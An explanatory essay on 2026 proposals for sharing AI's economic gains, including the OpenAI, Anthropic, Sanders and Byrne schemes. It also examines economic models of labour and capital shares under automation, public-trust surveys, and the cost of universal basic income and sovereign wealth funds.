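AI companies have begun to propose their own schemes. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) contrasts Sanders's compulsory transfer with an OpenAI-backed proposal for companies to donate a small stake, perhaps 1% to 5%. Voluntary donations avoid a fight over property rights, but the companies decide how much to give and can try to attach conditions.

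Many Americans are suspicious of AI companies' motives. In the June Verasight survey, 43% of respondents thought the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry mainly benefited the companies, 9% thought they mainly protected the public, 15% thought they did both equally, and 33% were unsure. People may judge a gift of shares more kindly than proposed regulations, but general trust is also low. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier.

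Surveys show distrust of both big technology companies and the government. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that 52% of voters considered big technology companies the greater threat to the country, while 47% chose big government. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that this doubt spans age groups and education levels.

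The Collective Intelligence Project's survey suggests that distrust of government could affect the choice of scheme. Asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% of respondents chose free public services and only 10% chose direct cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its money, 67% wanted cash sent straight to people, and 9% wanted government grants or better services. The project attributes the difference to people wanting public services but not trusting governments to deliver them, and 56% of respondents did distrust their government. People may also expect different things from a global fund than from their own country.

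Distrust could also reduce support for a basic income that replaces public services. *Social Trust and the Support for Universal Basic Income* (Gubello, 2023) uses a theoretical model in which people who trust the political system more are more likely to accept that exchange. People who doubt that the payments will last have good reason to want to keep existing hospitals and schools.

An equal payment to everyone leaves officials and companies little room to favour anyone, which should help where people trust neither. But most of the Collective Intelligence Project's respondents wanted limited funds to go to those in greatest need, which would require someone to decide whose need is greatest.

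## The 2026 proposals and the economic models behind them

Between April and August 2026, OpenAI, the chief executive of Anthropic, a US senator and a British member of parliament each proposed a way to share the gains from AI. They disagree about where the money should come from and whether governments should wait for job losses before acting.

### Four proposals

The earliest proposal, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls for a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to every citizen. Gardels points out in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that OpenAI left open who would finance the fund. Sam Altman has separately suggested that large companies hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year. If they did so by issuing new shares, their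 existing owners would still hold half of each company after 28 years.

OpenAI also suggested higher taxes on large capital gains, corporate income and lasting profits from AI, and perhaps on automated labour (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI calls all these ideas "early and exploratory". By June it had received more than 400 responses and was choosing recipients for research grants of up to $100,000.

In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argues that if AI causes a large and permanent fall in the demand for labour, many workers will need long-term support. This could be a universal basic income (UBI) funded by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, or an investment account for everyone. Until then, he prefers measures that keep people in work, such as tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs.

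Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework alongside the essay, with responses that depend mainly on the unemployment rate:

| Unemployment | Main responses |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for every American, wage top-ups for displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs, training |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, and monthly payments to people who have used it up or cannot find a first job |
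| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, possibly including a UBI or a public AI fund |

The payments to people who cannot find a first job would help a group that union contracts and ordinary unemployment insurance leave out. For the most severe stage, Anthropic lists possible taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use, but it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". It wants to start the investment accounts now because they grow slowly. At a 7% return, $1,000 becomes about $3,400 in 18 years, which would not replace a lost wage. The company also committed $200 million, according to Fortune (2026). It has since opened a research fund whose priorities include income support and workers' stakes in AI.

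Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on 18 June, would require any company with more than $200 million a year in AI sales to issue enough new shares to give the public half ownership, whether or not unemployment had risen. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to a public fund. Existing owners would keep their shares, but those shares would now represent half the company. Whenever the company later issued shares to anyone else, it would have to give the fund enough new shares to keep the public's stake at half.

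The bill covers firms that develop the largest AI models, run large data centres, make AI chips or produce advanced robots. A company with other businesses would first have to separate its AI business from them. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and place representatives on company boards. These representatives could put aims such as worker welfare and public safety ahead of profit. Meidner's plan in Sweden would have taken decades to give unions that much control, and it still provoked fierce opposition from owners.

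Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average value each year on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. Congress would also decide how to divide the money, so the payments would be no more secure than Alaska's dividend. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged the bill unlikely to become law under Republicans. Critics told The Center Square that the bill would drive AI companies abroad.

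In *A Piece of the Machine*, Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026) proposes that Britain create a National AI Dividend Fund, which would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help a company create value. For example, the government could offer earlier connections to the electricity grid. These would be worth a great deal to firms such as Microsoft, which have received connection dates as late as 2033. But companies could still build elsewhere, which limits what the government can charge.

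Byrne's fund would expand the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI firms. The government launched it in April with £500 million, according to City AM's *UK launches £500m Sovereign AI fund as Kendall backs ‘British winners’*.

| | Source of money | Who receives | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Undecided; governments and AI companies would agree on it | Every citizen | None for the fund | Discussion paper, April 2026 |
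| Amodei | Taxes on AI companies or capital gains | Everyone, under a UBI | A large, permanent fall in demand for labour | Essay, June 2026 |
| Sanders | Half the shares of large AI companies | US residents, through payments and services | A company passes $200 million in AI sales | Senate bill, June 2026 |
| Byrne | A share of the value that public assets help create | The British public, through a national fund | A company benefits from public assets | An MP's proposal, August 2026 |

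The Trump administration also favours public stakes in companies but has no plan for sharing the income. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) reports that Trump floated a national wealth fund in February 2025 but that his administration had made little progress on it by July 2026. Federal agencies had meanwhile struck 30 investment deals worth $27 billion with companies including Intel and U.S. Steel.

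In June 2026, Vice President JD Vance indicated that the White House would support buying stock in AI companies too. Trump spoke of AI companies "giving back something to the public", according to Fortune. The government has not assigned a use to the income from its current stakes. An annual payout of 4% of $27 billion would give each resident about $3.

### Three stages of automation

The proposals would draw money from different sources, and some of those sources may not last. Growiec and colleagues try to work out which will, using a model of who earns the income as AI improves. They start with a formula for the economy's output:

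Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

Here Y is output and K is physical capital, which includes robots, computers, ordinary machines and buildings. H is human cognitive work and AI is the work of AI software. G combines H and AI into the thinking that directs the machines. Growiec and colleagues assume that capital and thinking are both essential, so neither can produce anything without the other. When production needs two inputs, the scarcer one earns more of the income.

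What happens to workers depends on whether people and AI also need each other. In one version of the model, a number called ω measures how easily AI can replace people. It is negative when AI needs human help and positive when AI can do the job alone. If people and AI have equal weight in the formula, then:

people's share of the income from thinking = H^ω ÷ (H^ω + AI^ω)

| Units of AI per unit of human work | People's share if AI needs them (ω = −1) | People's share if AI can replace them (ω = 1) |
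|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 99 | 99% | 1% |

The same growth in AI can therefore raise workers' share of this income or almost eliminate it. Growiec and colleagues apply this reasoning to three stages.

In the first stage, AI is only a tool. The income going to AI may rise for a while, but as software becomes plentiful, skilled people become the scarce input. AI's share of national income then falls towards zero, and workers and the owners of physical capital divide the rest in stable proportions.

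In the second stage, AI performs some essential tasks alone but cannot do others. If AI handles diagnoses and paperwork at a hospital, the number of nurses limits how many patients the hospital can treat, so nurses' pay rises. Labour's share eventually settles at the same level as in the first stage, although inequality may stay high for longer. This assumes that displaced workers can move into the remaining jobs. A 55-year-old accountant may not be able to become a nurse, and their income could stay low even after labour's share has recovered.

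In the third stage, AI can do every essential task. A company can copy software onto as many computers as it has, but building more computers and robots takes time and materials. Physical capital becomes the scarce input, and its share of income rises towards 100%. The shares going to workers and AI software fall towards zero, though software companies may earn a great deal before that happens.

### Why tax capital or spread its ownership?

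If this is right, a tax on AI use is a poor long-run source of revenue. A token tax, for example, charges for each small chunk of text that a model processes. It could reduce inequality at first, perhaps even more than a tax on capital, because so few people own AI companies. But its revenue would shrink relative to the economy as AI software's share of income fell. Land can't move abroad, but natural resources earn less than 5% of national income, so taxes on land and energy would raise too little unless that share grew.

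Growiec and colleagues therefore favour either a UBI funded by taxes on capital or universal basic capital, in which everyone owns a share of productive assets. The two can pay people the same amount. If capital earns $100, a 40% tax and a 40% public stake both provide $40 to share equally. But a tax gives owners a reason to hide income or move it abroad every year, whereas with a public stake, the public already owns its share of the company. Growiec and colleagues think owners would have less reason to hide or move income under universal basic capital, though they call this speculative.

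Under universal basic capital, people short of money would sell their shares if they could, and ownership would become concentrated again. Growiec and colleagues therefore want to prevent people from selling or accumulating shares. But people then couldn't sell shares to pay for an emergency, and being able to do so is one of the main benefits of owning wealth.

The public also needs to own the right companies. Sanders's bill fits the model fairly well because it covers firms that make chips and robots or run data centres, as well as AI software firms. But it leaves out firms that only use robots, so a retailer that replaced its warehouse staff with them would keep all the savings. OpenAI's proposed fund would also invest in businesses that use AI, so it would gain from those savings if it held the retailer's shares.

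### Indexing and foreign ownership

A fixed payment shrinks relative to average income as the economy grows, even if prices don't change. Suppose a UBI starts at 20% of average income, and average income then grows by 10% a year. After ten years, the payment is worth less than 8% of average income. Recipients can buy as much as before, but the owners of capital have become far richer.

Growiec and colleagues would prevent this by linking the payment to income from capital. They expect capital owners to lobby for a slower-growing payment. A citizen's stake in companies rises and falls automatically with the value of those companies. The OpenAI Foundation, in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, suggests studying dividend formulas that adapt to changing conditions, which could soften the falls.

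Foreign ownership makes AI profits harder for a national government to tax, and it can also make inequality figures misleading. In the model, a country that imports AI may become poorer while its measured inequality falls, because the richest beneficiaries live elsewhere. One way to address the tax problem is to base each company's contribution on its sales in the country. Growiec and colleagues also want international cooperation on capital taxes.

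### What if AI companies stay highly profitable?

Growiec and colleagues assume that the owners of each input earn roughly what it contributes to production. A few dominant AI companies could charge much more than that, and *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models an economy in which they do. In the main results, the owners of AI keep earning about an eighth of national output from their intellectual property, however much capital accumulates.

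This leads to different advice for countries that import AI. Suppose a British insurer replaces its claims staff and pays an American AI company £10 million a year for a licence. The insurer deducts the fee from its profits, so Britain collects no corporation tax on it. A robot tax wouldn't apply either, because the work involves no robots. A 10% tax on the payment as it leaves the country would raise £1 million. Wossnig finds that this kind of tax, or one on AI sales within the country, reaches the foreign company's profits, while taxes on company profits, robots and computing largely do not.

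For countries that own the AI companies, such as the United States, Wossnig recommends progressive and wealth taxes. In the simulation, wealth taxes cut the Gini coefficient for wealth from 0.63 to about 0.15, while an income tax and a UBI hardly changed it. The 0.15 figure is implausibly low, given that the actual US figure is 0.75, but the difference between the policies makes sense because a UBI gives people money to spend without giving them assets. That may be enough to address concerns about living standards, but it would not address concerns about who controls the companies.

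Both models cast doubt on token taxes. Growiec and colleagues expect the income from AI software to dwindle, while Wossnig expects it to last but to flow abroad. Wossnig also reports a practical objection from the writer Dave Friedman, who says that the price per token has fallen roughly 200-fold a year. Suppose there is a fixed tax of $1 on tokens that cost $10. After a year at that rate, the same tokens would cost 5 cents and the tax would be 20 times their price.

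Neither model can show whether AI companies will keep their high profits, because each assumes an answer. Rapidly falling prices suggest strong competition but don't prove it, since leading firms can cut prices and still charge far more than their costs. A better sign would be whether AI developers' profits last once rivals offer models of similar quality. If those profits disappear while chipmakers and data centres keep earning high returns, the evidence would favour Growiec and colleagues' account. A country that imports AI could reasonably tax AI sales now, since both models allow for large AI profits in the early years.

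### Two sums

How far would the money go? First, take a UBI of $12,000 a year for every American adult, assuming 270 million adults and a GDP of $32 trillion:

$12,000 × 270 million = $3.24 trillion

$3.24 trillion ÷ $32 trillion = about 10% of GDP

This is the gross cost, and the net transfer would be considerably smaller.

Second, take a public fund worth $7 trillion that pays out 4% a year to 343 million residents:

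$7 trillion × 4% = $280 billion

$280 billion ÷ 343 million = $816 each, or roughly $800

The $7 trillion estimate for Sanders's fund comes from a press release by his office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The release promises more than $1,000 a person because it assumes a 5% payout. A family of four would receive about $4,100 a year at that rate, or $3,300 at 4%, which would help a poor family but would not be enough to live on. At a 4% payout, a fund would need $81 trillion to give every adult $12,000 a year, more than eleven times the estimate and about two and a half times GDP.

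Turning the shares into cash could also be difficult. The fund would own half of each company, so the companies would have to pay $560 billion in total dividends for the fund to receive $280 billion. Fast-growing companies often prefer to reinvest their profits. The fund could sell shares, but under the bill, no payout may require a sale. If dividends fell short, Congress would have to pay people less or find the money elsewhere.

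The $7 trillion is also based on share prices before the public takes control. Investors might value the companies less if board members could put other aims ahead of profit. Sanders's office says that AI companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if the companies lost value. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the payments would halve if the shares lost half their value.

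### When does it matter if people work less?

Cash payments reduce work somewhat, and the cost of that depends on how much of the economy's output still comes from human labour. If workers earn roughly what they add to output, then:

fall in output = labour share × fall in work

The table below assumes that people cut their total work by 5%, slightly more than the fall in recipients' hours in the OpenResearch trial. It also assumes that the government taxes wages at 30% and can tax half of all other income, since the rest includes items such as wear on equipment. The second and third economies are hypothetical and show how the arithmetic changes.

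| | Today | Transition | Near-full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | $32 trillion | $40 trillion | $64 trillion |
| Labour share | 50% | 30% | 5% |
| Output lost | 2.5% ($800 billion) | 1.5% ($600 billion) | 0.25% ($160 billion) |
| Wage tax lost | $240 billion | $180 billion | $48 billion |
| Cost of a $12,000 UBI as a share of GDP | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| Extra tax rate needed on wages alone | 20% | 27% | 101% |
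| Extra tax rate needed on capital income alone | 40% | 23% | 11% |

Today, a 5% fall in work would give people more free time but reduce output by about $3,000 per adult each year. It would also shrink the tax base that funds the UBI, and raising wage taxes to replace the lost revenue could reduce work further.

Under near-full automation, the same fall in work would hardly affect output. Even if people gave up half of the remaining work, output would fall by only about 2.5%. But the UBI would cost more than the entire national wage bill, so taxes on wages could no longer pay for it and the government would have to fund it from capital.

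At that point the danger is that a tax would reduce investment. If capital earned 95% of income, a 5% smaller stock of machines would cut output by about 4.75%, 19 times as much as a 5% fall in work would. Owners might build fewer data centres or build them in another country. The 11% rate in the table looks manageable, but it would rise to 21% if the UBI grew in line with GDP, and taxes on capital would also have to help fund other public services.

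Economists disagree about how strongly owners would respond. Wossnig, drawing on studies of existing wealth taxes, assumes that each percentage point of tax eventually moves about 2% of household shareholdings abroad, so a 3% wealth tax would move about 6%. That would be manageable, but those studies come from economies where many owners also have jobs and businesses that tie them to a place. A data centre operator with few employees may find it easier to leave.

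### The transition is the hardest stage

Between these two situations, a government has to protect people who have lost their jobs while the economy still needs others to work. The labour share doesn't distinguish between these groups. Output may barely fall if displaced translators stop looking for work, whereas patients wait longer if nurses cut their hours. A $12,000 payment may not lead many well-paid nurses to quit, but higher taxes on their wages could discourage them from working extra shifts just when those are most valuable.

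Raising the money is also difficult. Wage taxes bring in a shrinking share of national income, and AI companies may have high share prices but few profits to tax. Anthropic notes that the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital, so a shift of income from labour to capital reduces revenue just as more people need support. In Wossnig's simulations, a government that promised a universal income without adequate taxes fell into runaway debt.

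Consumption taxes could help during this stage. According to Growiec and colleagues, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue that a steady tax on spending does not discourage investment as a tax on capital can. It also collects money from wealthy owners whenever they spend. But UBI recipients pay it too. If a 20% sales tax raised prices by the full amount, a $12,000 UBI would buy only what $10,000 bought before. A consumption tax would also miss much of the economy if AI systems used a large share of output for purposes other than human consumption.

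Choosing when to start is difficult because the unemployment rate can miss a fall in demand for labour. It leaves out people who stop looking for work, and it stays low if displaced workers accept much lower pay. Anthropic acknowledges this and suggests also watching wages, workforce participation and labour's share of income. It also warns that some early measures, such as tax credits for keeping staff, tie income more closely to employment and so could do harm if job losses turned out to be permanent.

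A government could avoid part of this problem by paying out a fixed percentage of capital income from the start. Under the table's assumptions, a 10% tax on capital income would provide about $3,000 per adult today, $5,200 in the transition and $11,300 under near-full automation. The payment would stay small while the economy still needed most people's work and grow as machines did more of it. But $5,200 would not support someone who lost a job early in the transition, so that person would also need unemployment insurance or other help based on need.
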